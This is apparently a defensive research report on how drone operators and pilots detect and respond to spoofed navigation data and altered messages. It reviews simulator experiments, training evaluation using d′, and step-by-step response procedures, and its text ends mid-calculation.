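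Some of these misdiagnoses were reasonable. Two of the scenarios falsified the indicated airspeed, which an aircraft normally measures from air pressure, not from satellites. A student who saw it fall to zero had good reason to suspect a faulty instrument. The simulator also could not falsify the moving map, which still showed the true position. The results might have been worse with more convincing false data.

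The ten-second gap between beginners and advanced students should also be treated with caution. Durieux and colleagues call it highly significant, but they give a threshold of 7.71 for their test, and the correct value for comparing 30 people in three groups is about 3.35. Their statistic of 221.9 is far above both, but the mismatch suggests that they ran the test on something other than the 30 individual times.

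The study also reports how often students showed confirmation bias, overconfidence and other errors of thinking. One analyst recorded each error as "yes" or "no" from the students' behaviour, using a method nobody had validated. For example, the analyst could count starting the engine-failure procedure as a sign of bias, although it might also have been a sensible precaution. Durieux and colleagues treat these results as ideas for further research.

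### Lost trust after false alerts

Operators may switch off a system that produces too many false alerts, so an adversary may not need them to believe a false message for long.

Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Safety vs. Security*, recruited 30 pilots currently or recently qualified on the Airbus A320. After a practice flight, each pilot flew three simulated flights that included an attack. The pilots knew the study was about cyber attacks but not what would happen or when. An experimenter acted as co-pilot and could help with the controls but gave no advice on decisions.

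During one flight, the collision-avoidance system repeatedly issued instructions to climb or descend, although no other aircraft was near. Pilots have to obey such instructions within seconds. After following an average of four or five, 26 of the 30 pilots reduced the system's alerting level. Fifteen left it on a setting that still points out nearby traffic but gives no instructions, and the other 11 then switched it to standby, which gives no alerts. Of the four who changed nothing, three suspected that the alerts were false but thought it too risky to turn them down. The fourth did not know about the reduced setting.

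Another flight included a false terrain warning shortly before landing. Twenty pilots abandoned their first approach, and many of them said the decision was automatic. On the second approach, only one of the 20 did so again. Eight ignored the warning and landed, and 11 switched the warning system off. In total, 12 pilots switched it off, and none of them would have trusted it later in the flight.

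These pilots disabled safety equipment because they had learned, correctly, that its alerts were false. Obeying every instruction would also have been dangerous, because sudden climbs and descents can injure passengers and bring the aircraft closer to real traffic. Smith and colleagues consider the reduced collision setting a fair compromise. The experiment could not show how dangerous it would be to reduce protection further, because no real aircraft appeared among the false ones.

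In the third attack, false radio guidance led pilots down a path that was too high and ended at the far end of the runway. Twenty-six of the 30 pilots abandoned the landing, on average little more than a minute before touchdown. The other four could see the runway well enough to land. This was a good result for safety, but only eight of the 26 worked out that only the vertical guidance was wrong and kept using the horizontal guidance on their next approach. Eleven stopped using the landing system altogether because they could not tell which part was at fault.

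Operators who find a fault in a system often stop trusting the parts that still work. The patrol's operator, after learning that drone 2's position is false, might also stop believing its pictures, which are still reliable.

Trust can survive one bad experience, however. In Gontar and colleagues' experiment, pilots with a genuine beacon reported about as much trust in the aircraft's systems after a single false warning as without one. Pilots with a false beacon and no warning rated their trust at 3.95 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.49 for those who had neither an attack nor a warning. A missed attack may therefore damage trust more than one false alarm does, but the collision alerts show that repeated false alarms can damage it too.

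### Overtrust when no alert comes

Overtrust means relying on a system more than its accuracy justifies. One form is treating the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong.

The best evidence on this from military personnel comes from *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019). In the experiment, 32 Air Force officers supervised a simulated unmanned ground vehicle through eight scenarios. An automatic aid called a sentinel was supposed to alert them to cyber attacks. In some scenarios the sentinel detected an attack, in others it missed one, and in others it gave a false alarm.

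When the sentinel missed an attack, many officers sensed that something was wrong. They grew more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. Their decisions also varied widely. Of the 64 responses, 11 (17.2 per cent) were less desirable, and the researchers classed another 14 (21.9 per cent) as over-reliance on the system. The sample is small enough that a few different decisions would change these percentages noticeably.

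False alerts caused much less trouble, with 95.3 per cent of responses rated highly desirable. Alerts made the officers more suspicious only when combined with an attack. In *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, Gay suggests that an alert can prompt people to search more widely, and that suspicion may then form from what they find. If the vehicle is behaving normally, they find nothing and carry on.

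That sounds more reassuring than the three wrong turns after a false warning in Gontar and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that those pilots were flying by hand and had little attention left for a search. The warning also did not identify which system to check. A false alert is less harmful when the operator has time to investigate and knows where to look.

Overall, the more suspicious the officers were, the worse they and the sentinel performed together. A missed attack makes people suspicious and also makes the right decision harder to find, so this correlation would appear even if suspicion did no harm. An officer who felt no suspicion during a missed attack might have carried on with the mission.

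The effect of suspicion on speed is less clear. In the dissertation, Gay reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which at face value means that suspicious officers responded faster. In the article, officers who became suspicious without an alert took longer. The two results would agree if Gay gave faster responses a higher score in the dissertation.

The officers' background may have contributed to their overtrust. Gay and colleagues point out that the armed forces normally train operators to trust their systems. This training makes sense for equipment that rarely fails, because an operator who double-checks everything will be too slow. But it leaves operators poorly prepared for a system that seems to be working normally while an adversary feeds it false data.

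### Why people miss rare attacks

In most of these experiments something went wrong on nearly every flight, whereas a real operator might go months without seeing an altered message. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested the effect of rarity by giving participants 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 per cent were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate. Accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer, so each halving of the attack rate reduced accuracy by roughly the same amount.

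At 1 per cent, each person saw only three attacks, so the experiment is weak evidence about any individual. Layman and Roden's experiment with login alarms supported the same conclusion, but less strongly.

People may miss rare attacks because their response bias changes, even if their sensitivity stays the same. The drone operators caught 78 per cent of real attacks and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of genuine cases. Weeks of genuine messages might make them more reluctant to raise an alarm. If they then flagged only 2 per cent of genuine cases, they would catch 39 per cent of attacks, assuming that the evidence is normally distributed and their sensitivity has not changed.

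For 1,000 messages, 10 of them altered, the results would be as follows.

| Operator | Attacks missed | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to raise an alarm | 2 | 158 | 160 |
| Reluctant to raise an alarm | 6 | 20 | 26 |

An operator who is reluctant to raise the alarm makes far fewer mistakes and scores better on any measure of overall accuracy. Most people would gradually become reluctant, since they experience false alarms every day. This could be disastrous for the patrol, because one missed attack might lead to the loss of the convoy, while a false alarm wastes a few minutes.

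The same effect reduces the benefit of automatic filters, a problem Sawyer and Hancock call the "prevalence paradox". As an illustration, suppose an adversary sends 100 altered messages and the operator would miss 22 of them without a filter. A filter that stops 90 leaves 10, of which the operator would miss about two at the same hit rate. If the operator's hit rate drops to 39 per cent because attacks have become rare, about six get through. The filter is still well worth having, but it reduces the number of missed messages by less than 90 per cent.

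Sawyer and Hancock also consider whether an attacker could create this state on purpose. An adversary who can send false reports every day might do better to wait until the operator has stopped expecting them. A long quiet period is therefore not a good reason to reduce checks on the messages that could do the most harm.

Besides being rare, altered messages can be hard to spot because they look genuine. *What makes phishing emails hard for humans to detect?* found that people were least accurate with fraudulent emails that closely resembled genuine ones. This matters when judging a crew's performance, because a crew that spots crude forgeries may still miss a false flooded-road report that uses the neighbouring unit's normal wording.

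### From civil cockpits to military crews

Experiments with pilots and students can show how people in general cope with conflicting information. People have limited attention and tend to explain a strange reading with a familiar fault, and there is no reason to think military operators are different. But the rates and times in these experiments depend heavily on the task, so a unit should not use them to predict its own crews' performance.

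| Experiment | Participants | Advance information | Important difference from the patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (2018) | 36 adults | A message named the suspect drone | Large changes of direction; sessions of 18 minutes |
| Gontar and colleagues | 22 pilots | The study was supposedly about cockpit design | Flying by hand, with no way to ask for help |
| Smith and colleagues | 30 airline pilots | The study was about cyber attacks | Pilots could often see outside and abandon a landing |
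| Durieux and colleagues | 30 student pilots | They had answered questions about GPS and its risks | No alarms; one true map display |
| Gay and colleagues | 32 Air Force officers | An automatic aid could alert them | One ground vehicle instead of four drones |

Civil pilots can usually respond safely by climbing away and trying again. The patrol's operator may have no safe option. Recalling all four drones protects them from capture but leaves the road unwatched, which could fail the mission and could be what the adversary wants.

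A pilot can also often look out of the window. Good visibility helped several of Smith and colleagues' participants decide quickly, and they expected all three attacks to be harder to deal with in bad weather. A drone operator has only the drone's sensors and radio link, so every check depends on data that an attacker might have altered.

Military crews know they have an enemy, so they should suspect an attack sooner than the airline pilots did. They may also be able to check with another unit or an intelligence officer. But crews who expect deception may blame the enemy for an ordinary fault. A crew can also expect an enemy on the road without suspecting its own display, as the officers' over-reliance on the sentinel showed.

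That makes the officers the closest match for a military crew, but an imperfect one, because they may not have been experienced operators of the vehicle in the test and nobody's life depended on the simulation. In *Trust and Suspicion as a Function of Cyber Security*, a thesis from the Air Force Institute of Technology, Alshammari (2019) combined an experiment on unmanned systems with interviews and concluded that Air Force operators need training to detect and respond to attacks.

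## Training operators to detect altered messages

Alshammari's conclusion that Air Force operators need training leaves open what the training should contain and whether it would work. Researchers linked to the US Air Force tried several kinds of training between the late 1990s and 2003. Their experiments are old and some were small, but they are relevant because they tested ways to help people notice false data from a computer they normally trust.

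### Lessons, warnings and last-minute training

Biros, George and Zmud (2005), in *Inside the Fence*, describe a field experiment in which professionals solved work problems with data from a computer system. Some of the data was false. The researchers compared three ways of preparing people for this:

- classroom training some time before the task;
- a warning that the data might be of poor quality;
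- the same warning, together with "just-in-time" training immediately before the task.

Classroom training did not change how much altered data people found or how many false alarms they raised. The warning led people to find more altered data. Adding just-in-time training improved detection further, but people also rejected more genuine data. People who found more altered data solved the problems more accurately but took longer over each one, while those who raised more false alarms solved them less accurately.

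Even the best detectors found only 25 per cent of the altered data. How serious this is depends on how many messages an adversary has to alter. If it takes five to mislead the patrol, and the operator has an independent 25 per cent chance of catching each, the operator has a 76 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.75⁵). If a single false report about the bridge is enough, the operator will miss it three times out of four.

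Classroom lessons may still be useful despite this result. They came earlier than the other two kinds of preparation, so people may have understood them but not thought of them during the task. The warning also had an advantage it would lack on patrol, because false data did follow it. An operator who hears the same warning before every flight and finds no false data for six months has good reason to ignore it.

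### Two experiments with an air-defence simulator

In *The Effect of Contextual-Based Training on Artifact-Based Deception Detection*, Autrey (2001) tested training in a more military setting. Her 32 participants, mostly Air Force graduate students, acted as air defence commanders and decided which aircraft to shoot down. They received information about each aircraft directly from radars and over a computer network, which they knew an enemy might have tampered with. They had to press a button whenever the sources disagreed.

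Everyone completed two 20-minute simulations. Between simulations, one group learned to check the content of messages, for example whether the network's flight details matched the radar's. Another learned to count the messages about each aircraft, since none or too many could indicate tampering. A third group learned both checks, and the fourth had no lesson.

| Lesson between the simulations | People | Discrepancies found before | Discrepancies found after |
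|---|---|---|---|
| Content and number of messages | 7 | 21.6% | 17.3% |
| Content | 9 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Number of messages | 8 | 19.5% | 28.0% |
| None | 8 | 15.6% | 23.2% |

No group's score changed significantly. The group that learned to count messages improved by 8.5 points, but the group without a lesson improved by 7.6, so most of the gain may have come from practice with the simulator. In the second simulation, the counting group did significantly better than the content group, but it was already well ahead before the lesson.

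Autrey called the results inconclusive and gave candid reasons, several of which are useful to anyone designing an exercise:

- Participants had only about ten minutes of hands-on practice before the first simulation. By the time the second began, they had been working for over an hour and were probably tired.
- The button gave no response, so some people assumed it was broken and stopped pressing it.
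- Just over half of the answers to a quiz about the lessons were correct, so many participants had not understood what they were supposed to look for.
- The score fell by a point for every second that a hostile aircraft stayed in the airspace. Many participants watched the score to find out which aircraft were hostile, and did not compare the sources.

The scoring problem matters most for trainers. The participants had found an independent check, but it existed only in the exercise. Real commanders have no on-screen score that reveals which aircraft are hostile.

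The experiment also measured only the share of real discrepancies that people reported, so a group could have improved its result by pressing the button more often, without getting better at comparing sources.

Autrey concluded that training must be specific to the system and the task. She cites a 1998 study by Biros in which experience and suspicion at the time of the task improved detection but training did not. That fits the later field experiment, where a timely warning helped more than an earlier lesson.

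People also find fewer errors the longer they watch. Langhals (2001) studied this problem with the same simulator in *The Affect of Varying Arousal Methods upon Vigilance and Error Detection*. In a 20-minute simulation, 10 of the 55 aircraft had errors. Participants received a three-second tone at intervals, a pop-up window warning of a possible attack on the data, both, or neither.

Participants' ability to find errors declined significantly more slowly if they received both reminders than if they received none, both among people aged 35 and over and among younger people. The window alone also helped the younger group. Langhals had expected the reminders to work by making people more alert, but the evidence for this was mixed. Participants' own ratings of their alertness did not predict their overall level of vigilance in either age group. The ratings were significantly linked to how many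 errors people found and how quickly their performance declined, but only among the older participants. His text and tables are inconsistent about whether greater vigilance made people less productive, so it is unclear whether the reminders reduce productivity.

Twenty minutes is also too short to show whether a pop-up window would still work in its third week. The operators in GAO's example had learned to ignore a warning that was always red, and they would probably have learned to ignore the pop-up too. It seems safer to give a reminder only when a false message could do serious harm, such as just before the convoy leaves.

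### More suspicion or better judgement

Training can raise the share of altered messages that operators catch without improving their ability to tell altered messages from genuine ones. A typical course describes attacks, shows examples and stresses the damage they do. Trainees come away believing that attacks are common and harmful, so they need less evidence before they call a message altered. This change in response bias leads them to catch more altered messages but also to reject more genuine ones.

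Blair (2006) reports in *From the Field* that training in lie detection has generally made people more inclined to see lies. He randomly assigned 92 people from a criminal justice class to one of two courses, which were the same except that one also explained response bias. The explanation reduced or removed the shift towards seeing lies. It is easy to add to a course, though it may not work as well for machine messages.

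Autrey's review cites one study in which moderately suspicious people detected lies more accurately, and another in which interviewers who expected lies did no better than other interviewers. Trainers therefore need to measure detection skill separately from suspicion.

The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d prime"). It is based on a model in which each message gives the operator some amount of evidence that something is wrong. This evidence follows a bell curve for genuine messages and a second bell curve, of the same width but centred higher on the scale, for altered ones. The operator flags any message whose evidence passes a personal threshold. The value of d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. When it is 0, the curves coincide and the operator can only guess.

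d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 because half the curve lies below its centre, and z(25%) is −0.674 because a quarter of the curve lies more than 0.674 standard deviations below the centre. In Excel, it is NORM.S.INV.

Suppose a trainee judges 40 altered and 160 genuine messages before a course, and an equally difficult set afterwards. These numbers are illustrative. Before the course, the trainee flags 10 of the altered messages (25 per cent) and 8 of the genuine ones (5 per cent):

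d′ = −0.674 − (−1.645) = 0.97

After the course, the trainee flags 24 of the altered messages (60 per cent) and 40 of the genuine ones (25 per cent):

d′ = 0.253 − (−0.674) = 0.93

The trainee is no better at telling altered messages from genuine ones, even though the hit rate has more than doubled. A report that gave only the hit rate would therefore make the course look excellent when it wasn't. Without any course, the same person could have caught about 25 of the 40 altered messages by flagging messages more readily and wrongly flagging a quarter of the genuine ones. The last row of the table shows what a real improvement might look like.

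| Trainee | Altered messages flagged | Genuine messages flagged | d′ | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 10 of 40 | 8 of 160 | 0.97 | 81% |
| After the course | 24 of 40 | 40 of 160 | 0.93 | 72% |
| After a course that improves sensitivity | 24 of 40 | 8 of 160 | 1.90 | 88% |

Greater suspicion may still be worthwhile. If a false report could lead to the loss of the convoy, catching 14 more false reports might justify 32 more false alarms. But a commander can get that result by telling operators to check more reports, which is much cheaper than a course. Operators also need time for the checks. At a false-alarm rate of 25 per cent, an operator who reads 100 genuine messages an hour would stop to check 25 of them, but at three minutes each could check only 20 in that hour.

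With tests of this size, the change in a single trainee's d′ has a margin of error of about ±0.7, so the drop from 0.97 to 0.93 is not evidence of a decline, and a real gain of 0.5 could easily go unnoticed. Averaging the results of 25 trainees would reduce the margin to about ±0.14 at best. If a trainee flags none of the genuine messages, d′ becomes infinite, so testers usually add 0.5 to the number flagged and 1 to the total before they calculate each rate.

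The tests before and after the course also have to be equally difficult. Lankowski (2003), in *Training Effects on Judgment Accuracy in a Computer-Mediated Environment*, shows how much this can matter. In his experiment, 119 people, most of them Air Force officers, attended three sessions two weeks apart. At the start and end of each session, they watched, heard or read six interviews, three of them deceptive, and judged whether each person was lying. Most participants had a lesson on lie detection between the two tests, while a control group had none.

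The trained participants were right 51 per cent of the time before the first lesson and 73 per cent two weeks later, just before the second. Their false-alarm rate fell by 31 points. Since half the interviews were honest, accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of honest interviews that participants accepted, so the hit rate must have risen by about 12 points. More hits with fewer false alarms would mean better sensitivity.

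Before the third lesson, however, accuracy had dropped to 62 per cent. Each test used different interviews, and the researchers could match their difficulty only roughly. Each test had six interviews, so one easier interview can raise a person's score by 17 percentage points. Lankowski's analysis compared the trained participants with their own earlier scores, not with the control group, so it can't rule out that the second test was easier.

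The participants were also judging human liars. *Deception Detection in a Computer-Mediated Environment* (Dziubinski, 2003) reports that they were less accurate with sound recordings and text than with video, which offers more clues to a person's behaviour. A battery reading offers none of those clues, and a cloned voice need not sound nervous. The patrol's operators should therefore learn to compare sources rather than look for signs of lying.

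### A programme for the patrol

In the following programme, only the reminder before a task has direct support from an experiment on altered data. The other parts are reasonable choices, and a unit should be ready to change them if its own results are poor.

| Part of the programme | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Teach what each display depends on | Judgement, with some support from research on automation |
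| Practise one cross-check at a time | Judgement, and the overload in Autrey's experiment |
| Mix attacks with ordinary faults and clean runs | Judgement, and pilots' mistaken explanations in simulators |
| Give feedback after each run | Other fields, mainly lie detection |
| Make attacks rare in later exercises | Other fields, mainly the search of X-ray images |
| Give a specific reminder before the task | Direct evidence from Biros and colleagues |
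| Retest after a delay | Other fields, mainly training against phishing |

The course can start from the table of trusted messages. The instructor falsifies one source and asks which parts of the display are in doubt. If drone 2's satellite position is false, trainees should list everything else that depends on satellite signals, including clocks, but still trust what the drone's pictures show. The airline pilots who stopped using a whole landing system because one part was false needed this kind of knowledge about dependencies, and the pilots in Gontar and colleagues' study asked for it.

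Anania, Atkinson and colleagues (2020) support this approach in *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations*. They work for a US Navy training centre and reviewed research on teams of people and machines. They recommend that operators learn how a system works and get to use it, so that they trust it as much as it deserves. They warn that operators often fail to apply in the aircraft what they learned in the classroom. Their review is not about spoofing, and they did not test the recommendation themselves.

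**Single cross-checks.** Each drill then covers one comparison, such as the camera view against the map. A drill might contain 20 short examples, half of them altered, with false shifts that shrink from 600 m to 60 m. Some shifts should be too small to see, so that trainees learn when they need the inertial comparison instead. Autrey's participants had to learn a new system, watch several sources and fight a battle within 90 minutes. Operators who can already do one check quickly should have more attention left when several things happen at once.

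**Attacks, faults and clean runs.** Trainers next combine the checks in short missions. If every mission contained an inject (a false or altered message placed by the trainers), trainees would soon learn to call everything an attack, which is no better than the student pilots' habit of blaming a broken instrument. Out of 20 missions, five might contain an attack, five an ordinary fault, and ten nothing wrong. The same symptom should have different causes in different missions.

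| What the operator sees | Attack | Ordinary fault | Nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera view does not match the map | False satellite signals | The map is out of date | The camera is pointing to one side |
| "Bridge clear", after an earlier report of a truck | An adversary controls the drone | The image model missed the truck in shadow | The truck has left |
| "Road flooded, use the north track" | Someone stole a login | The other unit named the wrong road | The road is flooded |
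| A drone has not reported for two minutes | Jamming | The radio has failed | A hill is blocking the signal |

Scoring requires some clean missions, in which every message is genuine, because trainers need operators' responses to genuine messages to calculate the false-alarm rate and d′. Trainers should score an operator's explanation separately from the response, because someone who calls off a convoy for the wrong reason has still protected it but may need more practice in finding the cause.

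After each mission, the instructor replays it with the conflicting sources side by side and points out when the operator could first have noticed the attack. False alarms deserve the same attention as missed attacks, or trainees will learn only to be more suspicious. During the mission, the display should confirm that it has received a report without revealing whether the report was right. Autrey's experiment failed on both points because the button gave no confirmation and the score revealed the answer.

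The evidence that feedback helps is indirect. In one older study that Autrey cites, people judged lies more accurately when they learned whether their earlier judgements had been right. Knode (2003), in *Perceptions vs Reality*, analysed the same experiment as Lankowski and found that people's past results influenced their confidence and their opinion of the training, which predicted their later accuracy. But everyone in that experiment, including the control group, received feedback, so we can't tell how they would have done without it. Feedback from a few easy injects could also make people overconfident.

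Frequent injects help operators learn but are a poor guide to how they will perform on a quiet patrol, when attacks are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who study how people search images such as airport X-rays, found in 2005 that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. In 2007 they found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback partly remedied this by helping people stay ready to report a target during the quiet periods that followed.

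The patrol could copy this pattern. Early drills would contain many simulated attacks, and later ones would include an occasional attack in an ordinary training flight. Every few weeks, operators would spend ten minutes on a quick series of examples with immediate feedback. The length and timing are guesses, since nobody has tested them on drone operators.

When injects are rare, an individual operator's score is almost meaningless. A unit needs about 96 injects to estimate a hit rate near 50 per cent to within 10 percentage points. Twelve operators who each receive one inject per shift could reach that number in eight shifts, but the result would describe the unit, not any individual operator.

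Trainers also need a code word to tell everyone that a problem is real. An adversary might attack during an exercise, and an operator who assumes that every odd message is part of the exercise could ignore the attack.

Before a mission, the operator should hear a short warning about the most likely problem and the check that would reveal it. For example, "Satellite positions near the river were up to 100 m wrong yesterday. Compare the camera view with the map before you report on the bridge." This combines a warning with last-minute training, the two things that improved detection in the study by Biros and colleagues. Their participants also raised more false alarms, so the unit should record those too. If nothing has happened, leaving the warning out is better than repeating an old one.

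A test on the last day of a course only shows what people can do while the lesson is fresh. In a 2020 study of phishing training at a German public agency, employees still recognised more fraudulent emails four months after the course than before it, but the improvement had disappeared by six months. The patrol could retest operators three and six months after the course, using injects they have not seen before.

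The retest is more informative if some crews have not yet had the course. A unit can train a randomly chosen half of its crews, give everyone the same test, and then train the other half. Every crew still gets the training, and the unit can separate the effect of the course from that of ordinary experience or an easier test. In Autrey's study, the untrained group improved almost as much as the best trained group, so improvement after a course is not enough to show that the course worked.

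### When trainees learn to ignore sound warnings

Training on false warnings can teach operators to distrust true ones. Suppose the patrol's ground station warns the operator when a drone is about to hit the ground, and 95 out of 100 such warnings are true in normal service. In exercises, trainers make eight out of ten false because false warnings are useful training events. Layman and Roden's summary of earlier research suggests that people respond to roughly the percentage of alarms they believe to be true. If trainees carried the exercise rate into service and responded to only 20 per cent of warnings, they would ignore about 76 of the 95 true ones. These numbers are illustrative, but trainers could cause this kind of harm without noticing, because the trainees' decisions would be good ones within the exercise.

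Since 2023, false satellite positions have set off terrain warnings in airliners at cruising height, where there was no terrain to hit. Pilots are right to ignore these warnings, but the danger is that they may later react more slowly to a true one on the approach to an airport. No experiment described here measured this effect after a training course, so the precautions that follow are based on judgement.

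Trainers should track the share of true warnings of each type over a whole course and keep it close to what operators will meet in service, which means including plenty of true warnings unrelated to an attack. When a warning concerns an immediate danger, trainees should always protect the drone before investigating. They may discount the next warning only after an independent check has shown why it is false, and only while that reason applies.

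At least one exercise should combine false warnings with a true one. For example, a false satellite position might set off three terrain warnings over flat ground before the drone really does approach a radio mast. Smith and colleagues' flights with false collision alerts included no real hazard, but trainers can safely add one in a simulator.

The scoring should penalize ignoring a true warning much more heavily than obeying a false one. Obeying a false warning should still lose points, because a drone that climbs after every warning loses sight of the road and may become easier for the enemy to see. Otherwise, trainees could earn a perfect score by obeying every warning without checking anything.

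### Current training against spoofing

Much of the publicly known military training covers the loss of satellite navigation rather than its falsification. In early 2018 the US Air Force jammed GPS over parts of the western United States during Red Flag, a large air combat exercise in Nevada. Such exercises let crews practise using a fallback mode, which they would also need after spoofing. They give less practice in recognising a false position, because crews can usually see when jamming has cut off the signal.

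Spoofing is harder to practise outdoors because a false signal could mislead nearby airliners or ships. A unit can instead put the false position into a simulator or the software behind the operator's display. This trains the operator just as well but does not test whether the drone's receiver would have accepted the signal.

The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because of concern about attacks on GPS. Star sightings give a ship's officer an excellent independent check on position because radio signals cannot affect them. The method needs a clear sky and takes several minutes, so it would not help an operator who has 30 seconds to decide whether a drone is about to cross a border.

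Civil aviation has responded more directly to spoofing. In January 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert on how to recognise and deal with disrupted satellite navigation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency first published a bulletin on the subject in March 2022 and had revised it three times by July 2024. Both documents advise airlines and crews, but neither measures whether crews who follow the advice recognise spoofing more often.

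The simulator experiments with pilots do not fill this gap, because none of them compared crews who had completed a course with crews who had not.

Section 1512 of the US defence authorization act for 2026 requires some training on the security of military AI. A course limited to the threats named in that section would not cover a false position or a genuine drone at the wrong bridge.

Older advice on autonomous systems could work against this kind of training. Anania and colleagues cite 2012 recommendations by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board wanted unmanned systems in war games and in training before deployment, and a way for operators to report how the systems behaved. These are good opportunities to practise against spoofing. But the board also called for training that explicitly builds trust in autonomous systems. The Air Force officers who relied too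 heavily on their sentinel when it missed an attack already trusted it, and needed practice with a system that was sometimes wrong without showing it.

A unit that already runs such exercises could measure the results at little extra cost. For each message, the software would record whether it was genuine, whether the operator flagged it and how long that took. After a few months, the unit could calculate its hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′, and compare crews who had taken the course with those still waiting for it.

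## What to do when a message is suspected

An operator who suspects a message usually has to act before knowing whether it is false. The first steps should therefore do little harm if the message is genuine, and they should work whether a false message comes from an attack or a broken instrument.

### Procedures for airline crews

Aircraft suffer more from interference with satellite navigation than other vehicles do because more transmitters are in their line of sight, according to the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026). Aviation regulators have published detailed procedures for dealing with it.

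The shortest procedure is from the Australian regulator, CASA. *Recognising, mitigating and adapting to GNSS interference (jamming or spoofing)* (2024) tells pilots to keep control of the aircraft first, then choose a heading from the last reliable navigation data, and climb if they are too low to clear the terrain. They should next switch to another source of navigation, and notify air traffic control as soon as practical. A pilot can do all of this without knowing what caused the problem.

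The FAA's *ENR 1.17 Performance-Based Navigation (PBN) and Area Navigation (RNAV)*, part of the US regulator's published information for pilots, lists warning signs such as a wrong clock, a large jump in position, or other aircraft asking controllers for directions. Crews should verify their position with ground-based radio aids and, after landing, record the event in the maintenance log and file a report. The regulator revised its separate guide to interference in March 2026. Ryan's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports that the new version recommends independent time references and, after a suspected event, ground-based approaches where available.

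The European regulator EASA revised its bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* for the fourth time in July 2026. The bulletin warns that no cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing. It also gives standard radio phrases. For example, a pilot who doubts the aircraft's clock says "request time check", and the controller reads out the minutes and seconds, followed by the word "now".

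The most detailed advice comes from the GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), which collected it from flight crews, manufacturers and other experts. It suggests crews start preparing 45 minutes or 300 nautical miles before they expect spoofing. It also found that crews without proper guidance were inventing their own procedures, and that pilots could argue about what to do, sometimes close to the ground.

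### Eight steps for the patrol

Suppose the inertial check raises an alarm about drone 2. Its reported position is over fields, but its camera shows a river. It could cross the border in 30 seconds, and the convoy is due to leave in ten minutes. The times below are illustrative.

| Time since the alarm | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 seconds | Stop irreversible actions | The operator puts the convoy's release and all new search plans on hold |
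| 5–15 seconds | Keep the vehicle safe | Drone 2 turns to a compass heading away from the border and climbs clear of the terrain |
| 15 seconds–2 minutes | Check by an independent route | The operator finds a distinctive landmark in the camera view and compares it with the map |
| 2–2½ minutes | Move to a fallback mode | Drone 2 stops using satellite positions and navigates by camera and inertial sensors |
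| 2½–3½ minutes | Isolate the suspected source | The fusion software marks drone 2's position, its clock and the locations of its sightings as untrusted |
| 3½–4½ minutes | Warn others | The operator calls headquarters and the neighbouring unit on a known channel |
| 4½–5½ minutes | Preserve records | The station saves the drone's data and a copy of what the operator's display showed |
| From 5½ minutes | Restore trust | Drone 2 begins a test that lasts at least ten minutes |

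Drone 2 must be able to carry out the order to turn away without using the suspected source. If the operator sent it to a point on the map, the drone would navigate there using its false position. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup similarly suggests that pilots consider holding a heading while they investigate.

The check also needs to be independent of the suspected signal. The workgroup advises pilots to compare the aircraft's position with the one shown on a handheld satellite receiver, shielded from the horizon as far as possible. Spoofing is likely if the positions differ, but it can't be ruled out if they agree, because the same false signal may have captured both receivers.

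The operator should isolate only drone 2's satellite position, because the drone's pictures are still useful. The operator should also doubt every location reported since the last successful independent check, not just those since the alarm. If the operator last matched the camera view to the map 12 minutes ago, all locations from the past 12 minutes are in doubt.

A warning to others should give the place, the time, what is unreliable and what still works. Recipients should verify the caller, since an adversary could use a false warning to make them abandon a good source. The workgroup describes "spoofing fatigue", in which crews see interference so often that they stop reporting it. Sending one report when the interference starts and another when it changes would keep the burden small.

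Someone should save the records before anyone removes the drone's battery, because a restart may reset its clock. The records should include the raw satellite data, inertial readings, video and accepted orders. Ideally, the station starts saving its own data automatically when the alarm sounds. The NBAA (2026), an American business aviation association, encourages operators to report the equipment affected, how the crew responded, and any action taken after the flight. It also tells crews to note the time from a personal watch, since the aircraft's clock may be wrong.

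Drone 2 cannot pass its test before the convoy is due to leave. The operator can send drone 3 to look at the bridge, which takes three minutes, but has to recognise the bridge in the picture because drone 3's reported position may be false too. If the operator can't confirm the bridge this way, the convoy waits.

### When the signal looks normal again

A normal display does not prove that the problem is over. The adversary may have paused, or the false signal may have left wrong data in the receiver. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup warns that a receiver can seem to recover and still fail later in the flight.

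The workgroup tells crews to be certain that spoofing has ended before they reconnect the receiver to the navigation computer. It suggests waiting for a period of normal readings, for example ten minutes, with the correct time and date, a ground speed that fits the airspeed, and a consistent position and altitude. It says that in most cases only a hard reset guarantees that the receiver is sound.

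The patrol's test could require all of the following:

- ten minutes without an alarm, after a restart of the receiver if the drone can do this safely in flight;
- the correct time, according to a clock that does not use satellites;
- a satellite speed that agrees with the inertial sensors;
- a camera view that matches the map at two distinctive landmarks.

An adversary who knows the test can send accurate positions for ten minutes and then start another slow drift. The operator should therefore check landmarks more often for the rest of the flight. If any part of the test fails, drone 2 stays in its fallback mode until it lands.

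This test is suitable for a drone that received false signals, but not for a compromised one. A compromised drone must be brought to the ground, given new keys and have its software reinstalled before the patrol trusts it again.

### Continue, check or abort

The operator can continue as if the message were true, check it, or abort the action that depends on it. Suppose a needless abort costs 1 and acting on a false message costs 20. If p is the probability that the message is false, the expected costs are

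continue: 20 × p
abort: 1 × (1 − p)

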